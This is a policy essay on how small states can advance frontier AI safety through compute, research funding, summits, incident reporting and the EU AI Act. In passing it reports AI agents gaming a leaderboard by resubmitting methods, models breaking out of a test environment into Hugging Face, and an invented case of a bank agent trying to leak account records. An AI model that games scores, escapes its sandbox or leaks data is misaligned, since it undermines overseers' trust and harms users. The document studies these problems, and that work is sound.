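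Openness has already attracted one other small state. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what data the model had learned from, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

But an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can handle images and audio and is better at using tools, but Artificialy still finds it worse than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. A model that struggles with such tasks isn't much use to safety researchers studying how an agent might hide what it is doing. Researchers can turn to stronger open-weight models, many of them Chinese, but those usually come without their training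 data.

Apertus also needed a lot of computing power. Its largest training run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The project's community lead admits that people disagree about how much public computing time it should get. Andrey, the Swiss member of parliament, would offer both Apertus and Alps to a decentralised "AI CERN", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva.

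### What is too big for Alps

A lot of safety research depends more on having a fairly capable model than on having a huge computer. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal numbers to work out how it reaches its answers, takes only a handful of chips for a model of Apertus's size. So does most fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, whether to fix a fault or to create one for study. Training a mid-sized model from scratch to test the effect of a change in the data needs more chips, but Alps has enough.

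Alps is too small for research on how the largest training runs go wrong, including whether a fix lasts through months of further training at full scale. A bigger computer wouldn't help with questions about behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, because their developers keep the weights private.

Coles and colleagues mention that countries and cloud companies have announced sites of 100,000 GPUs, about nine times as many chips as Alps has. By October 2025, Amazon had almost half a million of its own Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic, about 46 times as many as Alps has. Each does about two-thirds as much arithmetic per second as an Alps chip, so the gap in computing power was about 30 to one. Newer clusters are probably further ahead.

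California's threshold gives another way to measure the gap. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a model at six operations per parameter for each token of text, so for the larger Apertus it comes to

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a sixteenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations took 6 million GPU hours, 10²⁶ would take about 95 million. Alps has 10,752 GPUs, which provide about 94 million GPU hours in a year. Training one model that just reached the threshold would therefore occupy the whole machine for a year without a break, leaving no time for chemists, weather forecasters or other users.

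### AI agents as safety researchers

Useful safety experiments can be done on small models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to fix ten faults in open-weight models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception (stating a falsehood despite having the correct information), sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and following instructions hidden in a document.

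Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature, choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any result. It would then train the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the model and posted the result on a leaderboard, from which the other agents could copy code. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to train the model on a stronger model's answers.

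Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75 percent of the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 percent but the geometric mean is 43 percent. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

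According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans tackled. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

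A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### What Alps could run in a year

If Switzerland divided the 8.5 million GPU hours from its third call evenly among the nine topics in its next call, safety would get about 940,000 hours. The table shows how many experiments of different sizes those hours would allow. The first row adds half an hour of testing to the half-hour of training that Chen and colleagues allowed, and the third scales down the GPU hours used for the larger Apertus model in proportion to parameter count.

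| Experiment | GPU hours each | Number in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Try one cure on a small model | 1 | 940,000 |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 chips for a day | 1,536 | about 610 |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch | about 690,000 | 1 |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch | over 6 million | none |

Switzerland, then, has enough chips for small experiments. All 1,601 attempts in the August study would need only about 800 GPU hours of training. The agents cost more than the training. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour per agent, so 150 attempts by five agents over 48 hours cost up to $960, or $6.40 per attempt. At that price, 940,000 attempts would cost $6 million, about as much as the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly grant from the ETH Board, and the money would go to an American developer.

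Agents could still help a country that has plenty of chips and few researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) says that a shortage of people holds back alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended). In the August study, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people had chosen the faults, and the agents had a target only because benchmarks for those faults already existed. A country would still need people who can build a good benchmark and notice when an agent is gaming it.

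Developers can run the same agents on many more chips than Switzerland can on Alps, its supercomputer in Lugano, so using Alps to produce another thousand methods for reducing sycophancy would probably add little. Switzerland could contribute more by writing a benchmark for a fault that nobody measures yet, perhaps one that appears only in Romansh, and then having the agents work on it.

It is also unclear how far cures found on small models carry over to large ones. In the August study, they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but a model 4.7 times the size of a 2-billion-parameter one still has fewer than 10 billion parameters, and frontier models are far bigger. In another run, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that automated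 research can work at the frontier, but the agent developed that cure on the large model itself, so the result doesn't show whether a Swiss group's small-model cures would work there.

Alps could help reduce this uncertainty. Chen and colleagues also had 12 agents spend a week on an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten faults together. A Swiss team could repeat that experiment, then check whether fixes developed on 2-billion-parameter models work as well. This would not show whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not test. It could also miss any faults that appear only when an agent works for days.

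### Shares and data-centre sites

Small states can also offer capital and land. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Alphabet and Microsoft. Singapore's GIC co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, took part.

Norway's fund has used its shares to ask companies about AI. In 2023 it published its expectations for responsible AI, which include board oversight and risk management. The following year it backed a shareholder proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with about 37 percent of the vote. There is no well-known case of the fund going much further and asking a frontier developer to let outsiders test a model before release, though it may have done so in private meetings. At Alphabet, the founders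 control more than half the votes, so outside shareholders would lose even if they all voted together.

GIC was better placed, since lead investors in a private company help negotiate the terms. It may have asked for safety conditions, but neither GIC nor Anthropic mentioned any when they announced the deal. Both countries' funds exist to earn returns, and Norway has favored returns over ethics when the two conflicted. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions during a review, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in big American technology companies.

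The Nordic countries also have cheap, clean electricity and a cold climate, which suits data centres. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a site near Narvik in northern Norway with room for 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Microsoft later signed up for computing power there. The Norwegian government wants more of this business, and its 2026 joint statement with Britain covers commercial hosting of national computing. Nordic governments set terms on electricity and land, but there is no well-known case of one allowing a site only if the tenant tests its models in a certain way.

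Norway already requires data-centre operators to register. As a first step, it could also ask them whether a site trains models above a given size. It would have to impose any stricter condition, such as outside testing, before construction, and a developer that disliked the condition could take the project to Sweden.

### Paying for the race and losing the researchers

Critics object that some of this money speeds up the race it is meant to make safer. They are clearly right about share purchases, since GIC's investment helps Anthropic buy chips. Research can have the same effect. Hallucination, which means making claims that the source doesn't support, was one of the ten faults in the August study, and a model that hallucinates less is easier to sell. If a Swiss university provides a fix for free, the developer can spend the money it saves on a more powerful model.

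That is a reason to choose projects carefully, but hardly a reason to fund none. A benchmark that exposes a dangerous fault gives a developer more work before release. Research on memorisation or poisoning would also protect public bodies that run open models themselves. The Swiss call lists safety alongside efficiency and scale among the ways to advance "core AI capabilities", so it does little to distinguish projects that restrain developers from those that help them sell their products.

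The other worry is that developers will hire the researchers a state trains. Researchers in Switzerland can join OpenAI or Anthropic without leaving the country, because both have opened offices in Zurich. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the most cash a project on Alps can get would pay one person for about a year. Developers offer far more money, as well as access to models that no university can study from the inside.

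A researcher who leaves may continue doing safety work, and their published methods remain available, but the state loses someone who can judge a developer's claims without being paid by that developer. EPFL's call funds projects for one year, which is too short to keep such people. Permanent posts would cost more than spare computing time, but Switzerland could pay for a few from a budget now spent mostly on chips.

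## The case for hosting talks and proposing common rules

Developers have to act on findings from tests and published research only if a government requires it. The US and Chinese governments have the most power over developers, but each is wary of signing anything the other has drafted. Supporters of diplomacy think this leaves an opening for small states. Switzerland and Norway have no frontier developer to favour and threaten neither side, so they can invite both. They can also propose a draft agreement, and the first draft often shapes the final one. Miro Plueckebaum, who founded the Singapore AI Safety Hub, made a similar case for Singapore in The Business Times in September 2026, calling it a natural convenor and testbed.

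### Venue, chair and text

Hosting can mean providing the venue, chairing the talks or proposing the text, and these roles bring very different amounts of influence.

A small state gains little from only providing a venue for talks. The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two delegations published no agreement. In 2025 their trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, so rivals who want to talk can easily find a host. A state gains more by organising its own summit, because it then chooses the guests and can decide, for example, whether to invite Chinese laboratories.

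A chair decides which topics come first, who meets in the small groups where most of the bargaining happens, and when to offer a compromise. Singapore's diplomats are good at this. Tommy Koh presided over the end of the UN negotiations on the law of the sea, and Burhan Gafoor chaired UN talks on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025. But chairs lose their authority if delegations suspect them of favoring their own countries.

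Anyone can propose a text without an invitation. A first draft influences the outcome because delegations have time to contest only a few paragraphs. A delegation that dislikes a paragraph has to argue for removing it, and somebody has to argue for adding any topic the draft leaves out. But the draft has this influence only if the powerful parties agree to negotiate from it, and they can write their own instead.

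### What neutrality means

The Hague Conventions of 1907 require a neutral state to stay out of other countries' wars and give neither side military help. Switzerland could therefore regulate American AI companies or criticise China in public without breaching its legal neutrality. But a mediator needs both sides to believe that it will treat them fairly, and legal neutrality can't guarantee that. After Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Moscow declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia.

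Singapore has no comparable legal status. It belongs to no military alliance and takes positions issue by issue, and in 2022 it imposed sanctions on Russia. It can speak to both Washington and Beijing because it does business with both and hosts companies from both. That position would be hard to keep if either power made it choose between American and Chinese AI.

Norway and Finland are in NATO and depend on the United States for their defence. Membership doesn't rule out mediation, and Norway had been a member for more than 40 years when it brokered secret talks between Israel and the Palestinians in 1993. But the United States was not a party to that conflict, and it would be a party to talks on frontier AI. China might see rules drafted by a Nordic country as Western, and Norway might hesitate to include anything that would anger the United States.

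Staying outside an alliance also has disadvantages. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have given 18 allies and partners almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. The list included Norway, Finland, Denmark and Sweden, but not Singapore or Switzerland, which would have faced limits. Iceland, a NATO member, was also missing, so neutrality can't have been the only reason for leaving a country out. The US government withdrew the rule that May, before most of it took effect.

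### The September call

The Nordic initiative began with alarm at what AI companies were saying about themselves. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, remarked that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 16 September 2026). He was already in close contact with other leaders about AI. On 21 September, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the September call at the United Nations in New York.

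The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland is less than a page long and has three demands.

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
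- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's abilities cross agreed thresholds.

The leaders' wording is softer than some of the coverage suggests. They included mandatory testing in their requests to companies, although a company can't make testing mandatory for its competitors, and they did not promise to legislate for it at home. They asked UN members only to "explore" the idea of a new institution. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the call as one for binding government oversight, which goes further than the text. The vague wording probably made it easier for Germany, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates to sign the same text.

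Published counts of the signatories differ. The launch list had 22 names, but two were from Finland and one was the European Commission's, which leaves 20 countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the same figure. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries, perhaps counting Finland's two leaders separately. By late October, AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) gave 22, while Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, had already reported more than 30. The call stayed open for endorsement, so the number may well have grown, but only the count of 20 countries and the Commission matches a list of names.

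France, Sweden and Switzerland were not on the launch list, and the higher totals are not evidence that any of them joined later. Stanciuc also noted the absence of the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. The call was therefore missing the home governments of nearly all frontier developers.

Eleven of the 20 launch countries are in NATO, which supports the suspicion that this is a Western project. But South Africa and the Emirates belong to the BRICS group alongside China, and Kazakhstan borders China. A US draft would have had trouble attracting all three. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also welcomed the initiative, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), though only member states can create the institution it mentions.

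### After the launch

On 28 October, Norway and Finland held a virtual leaders' meeting with the Commission and, by AsiaOne's count, 22 countries. The leaders discussed cooperation on managing risks, trust in the safety and security of frontier models, and common rules. Afterwards the two hosts announced that experts from interested countries would continue the work. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) noted that they gave no timetable.

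Norway plans to follow up the September call by making frontier AI safety the main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, Nordic Defence Sector reported. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, told colleagues about the plan in Copenhagen on 6 November. The ministers also agreed that their region relies too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services.

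Chairing eight friendly countries is a modest job, but it lets Norway involve Sweden and Lithuania in the details without first asking them to sign anything. Both take part in this cooperation but were missing from the call's launch list. A shared form for incident reports, for example, would need agreement among officials but no treaty.

Finland also took the ideas to Paris, where on 9 November it joined governments and AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The September call had included both ideas seven weeks earlier. This overlap doesn't prove Nordic influence, since California had already put incident reporting into law in 2025 and testers had been asking for earlier access for years.

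The Paris text also differs in emphasis. The September call devotes one short paragraph to AI's promise before turning to its dangers, while the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) opens with economic, scientific and social progress and presents safety as a foundation for wider adoption. Each group of drafters set its own starting point, and a later negotiation would differ depending on which text it used.

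### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore began with scientists, who had an easier subject to agree on. In April 2025 it gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries, many of whom were in town for a large machine-learning conference. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from American universities such as MIT, and from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The following month they published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

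The document sorts research problems into three areas.

- Risk assessment covers ways of measuring what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. It includes audits, forecasting and secure arrangements for outsiders to test a model without stealing it.
- Development covers building systems that are trustworthy from the start. Researchers have to specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and then verify that it does.
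- Control covers what happens once a system is running, such as monitoring it, stopping it if it misbehaves, and making society better able to withstand failures.

The idea is defence in depth. If developers fail to remove a dangerous tendency in training, assessment may find it before release. If assessment misses it, monitoring may still catch it in use.

The organisers circulated a draft that drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, then revised it using participants' comments. Bengio, who chairs that report, was on the planning committee, along with the American physicist Max Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. The choice of subject made agreement much easier, because participants only had to agree on which problems deserved study and nobody had to accept a limit on their own laboratory. The organisers also concentrated on research that rivals can share without giving away much of an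 advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. For example, developers in both Beijing and San Francisco could use a better way to detect deception in a model.

This was an achievement at a time when the two governments agreed on little, and Singapore held a follow-up meeting in 2026. But it cost the participants little, since a laboratory can endorse a research topic without funding it. A list broad enough to satisfy 100 researchers also gives a funder little help in choosing between topics. Singapore's own grants could show whether it takes the list seriously, but it has not published how much it spends on safety research.

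### A framework convention

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore every option, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He raised the convention as an idea for discussion, without a draft. Garekar reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework at the assembly.

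A framework convention is a treaty in which countries agree on a goal, some general principles and a regular conference, and leave the hardest issues for later. They then negotiate specific limits, usually in separate protocols that each country can join or refuse. UN members took this approach to climate change in 1992. Countries can sign such a treaty before they agree on, say, which AI abilities should trigger an inspection, but they can also keep meeting for years without ever agreeing. They took five years to produce the climate convention's first protocol with binding targets, and most of today's frontier models will be obsolete in that time.

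Balakrishnan mentioned two bodies as possible models. The International Telecommunication Union helps countries keep their radio signals from interfering with each other, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. He also compared AI rules to traffic lights, which people understand in the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore.

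Traffic lights fit the telecoms comparison better than the nuclear one. When everyone else stops at red, a driver who ignores the signal is likely to crash, so the rule largely enforces itself. Agreed radio frequencies work in much the same way. But a rule that delays a model for three months of extra testing needs inspections and penalties, because a company that skips the tests while its rivals obey gets to market first. Balakrishnan recognised the problem, telling the assembly that it was too late to call for a halt because of the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake.

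A small state's draft should therefore have the best chance of being adopted on matters where everyone gains from doing the same thing, such as the format of a test result or the definition of a serious incident. Persuading the leading developer to slow down is much harder, even with a well-written draft.

### Incident reports and the aviation model

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chose one of these easier matters at the October meeting. He told the other leaders that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments also run into serious failures and near misses. Many of these don't trigger any existing reporting duty. Wong proposed a pilot in which interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what to record, then work out how to exchange reports securely.

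Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes. Wong wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead the practical work and build on existing efforts. In their statement after the meeting, the hosts did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

Wong's model was aviation, which learns from its failures. International rules generally put the country where a crash happens in charge of the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part. The investigation aims to prevent another accident rather than assign blame. Ethiopia led the investigation when an American-built Boeing 737 MAX crashed there in March 2019. Singapore barred the type from its airspace two days after the crash, a day before the United States grounded it.

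People report near misses through separate, confidential systems. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent these reports to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Without that protection, a pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway would have a strong reason not to report it.

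Wong's pilot program resembles the NASA system much more than the crash investigations. It would not give Singapore the right to demand a developer's records the way a crash investigator can demand a flight recorder. A hospital could report what its AI agent did, but often only the developer could explain why.

A useful report would still need quite a lot of detail. The table shows what it might contain, using an invented case in which a bank's customer-service agent tries to send account files to a stranger and a mail filter blocks the message.

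| What to record | In this case | Why others need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Product name, version date and cloud provider | To check whether they use the same one |
| Tools and permissions | It could read customer files and send email | To judge what it could do in their own systems |
| Task and behaviour | Asked about a refund, it attached 300 account records | To recognise the same failure |
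| Harm or near miss | No data left the bank | To rank its seriousness |
| What stopped it | An outgoing mail filter | To copy the safeguard |
| Repeat attempts | It happened again in 3 of 20 reruns | To separate a lasting fault from a freak event |
| Amount of use | 50,000 conversations a month | To estimate how often it happens |
| Developer's response | Told on 4 May, fixed on 19 May | To know whether the warning is still current |

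The first line, which names the model, will cause the most trouble. Companies may call the name commercially sensitive, but a bank can't act on a warning without it. Participants could share the name only among governments, which would then have to warn their own banks and hospitals quickly. How to trigger the fault might need to stay secret until the developer has fixed it.

Pooling reports helps most with rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and each of 20 countries has 50,000 conversations a month. One country should then expect λ = 0.5 cases a month. Two cases are about the minimum for anyone to suspect a pattern, and if the cases are independent, the chance of at least two is

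1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

A country that expects λ = 0.5 cases has about a 9 percent chance of seeing at least two. All 20 countries together should expect λ = 10, which raises the chance above 99.9 percent. This assumes that people notice and report every case. If they report only one in ten, the pooled λ falls to 1 and the chance drops to 26 percent, so getting a bank's staff to report may matter as much as recruiting another country.

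Voluntary reports are useful for spotting a fault that several users share. They can't show which model is safest, because a popular model will attract more reports than an obscure one, and careful users will report more than careless ones. Small states could start the pilot without any developer's help, since their own hospitals, banks and ministries would supply the reports. The pilot would also give foreign governments information that California's reporting law doesn't promise them.

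### Geneva and the Basel comparison

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, after earlier summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities: using AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and securing the conditions for reliable and responsible AI. Frontier risks fit under the second priority, but the government did not name them in either.

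Fabiola Gianotti, who led the CERN physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of carrying out the plans. She will help set the summit's themes, recruit senior participants and encourage any initiatives that come out of it. Her CERN background suits the job because the laboratory has long persuaded governments to pay for shared machines even when they disagree about much else.

The government expects to spend nearly CHF 6 million organising the summit, more than the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly grant from the ETH Board. Sponsors may also contribute, but the government says they will have no influence over the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. That promise matters because the most likely sponsors include companies whose conduct the summit should discuss.

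Andrey, the Green member of parliament, wants the summit to provide an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as well as standards and the capacity to test against them. Andrey writes that the government hesitated at first but has since become more ambitious. The government supports the cross-party motion on AI, but the motion binds it only if both chambers of parliament approve it.

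For more than fifty years, central bankers and supervisors have met in Basel to negotiate rules for banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Andrey thinks Geneva could play a similar role for AI, as the place where the world negotiates rules for the systems that pose the greatest risks.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began in 1974, after a German bank collapsed and caused losses at banks in other countries. Its standards have no legal force, but its members write them into their own law. The best known, from 1988, required banks to hold capital (money that can absorb losses) equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted for risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full and home mortgages at half, so a bank needed CHF 8 billion of capital for CHF 100 billion of company loans, but CHF 4 billion for the same amount of mortgages.

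This precedent is encouraging because it shows that rules without legal force can change what large companies do. But AI has no equivalent of the 8 percent figure. Computing power is only a rough proxy for risk, and regulators have no agreed way to add up a model's risks in biology, hacking and loss of control.

The Basel Committee has also been effective partly because its members supervise banks at home and can inspect their books. Few governments have comparable powers over AI developers. Switzerland has a seat on the committee because it has large banks to supervise, but on an AI committee in Geneva it would only be the host. It would provide the venue and chair the talks for two days, while the decisive members would be the American and Chinese authorities that can give orders to frontier developers.

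### Capacity before a new institution

Komaitis supports the September call's demands for testing and independent evaluation but doubts that a new global institution should come next. Too few organisations can examine a frontier model for themselves, so governments risk relying on the companies they want to regulate for the evidence they need to do so. A new institution would start with the same weakness.

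Komaitis would rather follow the example of the internet, which has no central authority. Separate organisations set its technical standards, hand out its addresses and coordinate its names. When the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, the United States set up a response centre, but it never became a world authority. Other countries and companies created their own teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them. Komaitis wants AI evaluators to develop in the same way, close to where people use the models. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a failure that one in Silicon Valley would miss. Common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models would let evaluators compare and reuse each other's results.

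The weak point is access. An internet security team could usually disconnect or repair the machines on its own network, while an evaluator in Nairobi can't repair an American model and may not get to see it before release. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and includes access among the things evaluators need. But even twenty excellent institutes would depend on the developer's goodwill for access unless some government could require the developer to cooperate. The call's proposed institution is one attempt to organise such a requirement.

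Negotiating an institution would take years, but countries could train evaluators in the meantime, so the order matters less than the disagreement suggests. The call includes a request for expertise in every region, and Wong's proposal for small groups that build on existing work is close to what Komaitis has in mind. Komaitis is most persuasive about money and people. Norway has few officials who understand frontier models, and if they spend two years negotiating the statutes of a new body, they won't be testing models during that time.

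### More than a group photograph

Andrey warns that some summits end with a group photograph and few change the course of events. To judge which kind the Geneva summit was, one would have to find someone who acted differently because of it.

A summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced a commitment that outsiders could check. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The commitment named the companies, specified a document and set the next summit as the deadline. However, some of the companies had already published a framework, so those frameworks did not result from the summit.

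Recent meetings are harder to assess. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed France's Paris Call in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained the document lacked teeth. Two weeks later Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, hosted a UN special summit on AI safety. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* carries the Finnish government's account of the summit's main message, which was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, with benefits shared more evenly. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the September call. It would be difficult to show whether anyone had kept a promise as general as the summit's main message.

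One simple way to judge a summit is to cross out everything in its final text that the signatories had already promised elsewhere. If nothing is left, the text changed nothing. Any new commitments should say who will act and by when, and an office with staff and a budget should still be working on them a year later. Attendance also matters, and a mid-level official from the Chinese ministry that regulates AI may be worth more to Geneva than another head of government from a country without an AI developer.

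These checks would miss one real benefit, which is that officials who have met are more likely to contact each other in an emergency. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the organisers of any disappointing summit can claim it. Switzerland could make the Geneva summit easier to judge by asking each government to bring a report, in a common format, on a real incident in its own hospitals, banks or ministries. Governments could prepare these reports without any developer's permission, and any that arrived without one would know what to work on next.

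## The case for bargaining as a group

A summit host can invite a frontier developer to Geneva but can't make it change a model. Supporters of collective bargaining think small states could if they acted together. A developer can ignore one small market, but it needs large markets, advanced chips, sites for data centres and skilled researchers. Countries without a frontier developer have a good deal of each. Chatham House lists pooling as one of four routes open to middle powers, and argues that collective action makes it harder for a superpower to isolate or coerce any one member.

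The Nordic countries, Singapore and Switzerland have about 43 million people between them, fewer than Spain, so they would need larger partners such as Germany or Japan. Those partners would largely decide what the group asked for, and they might prioritize cheaper or more reliable access to models over safer models.

### The EU's market

The EU has the strongest position because it can already enforce its demands by law. A company that wants to sell a model there has to follow the AI Act, and the European Commission can take the model off the market if the company doesn't.

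The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how to do this. Its safety chapter names risks that companies must examine, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Signing is voluntary. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission, though Meta refused in 2025. The Act still binds companies that haven't signed, and they must show in some other way that they comply. Signatories aren't legally presumed to comply either, because only a formal European standard creates that presumption, and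 Schwab and colleagues found that none yet exists for general-purpose models.

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion.

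Other parts of the Act start to apply at different times. A package of amendments postponed some of them and added a new ban (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over those companies, and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
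| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the rules that matter most for frontier models are in force, and the postponed rules mostly concern how other organisations use AI.

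The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of their safety incidents, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. An Icelandic ministry could send the same questions, but neither company would have to answer.

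The AI Act covers more than the EU's AI Office can check. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff that month (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others also warned that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs to be able to verify.

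Using market access as leverage also hurts Europeans. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new versions of its Llama model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. If the AI Office withdrew a leading model, European hospitals and software companies would lose it while their American competitors kept it. The United States might retaliate too, which is why Leicht doubts, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, that the EU would enforce a rule that seriously hurt a developer.

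### What EU members gain

Denmark, Finland and Sweden share in this power. Their ministers vote on changes to the Act, and their regulators can ask the AI Office to use its powers over a model. The three countries also benefit from investigations that none of them could carry out alone.

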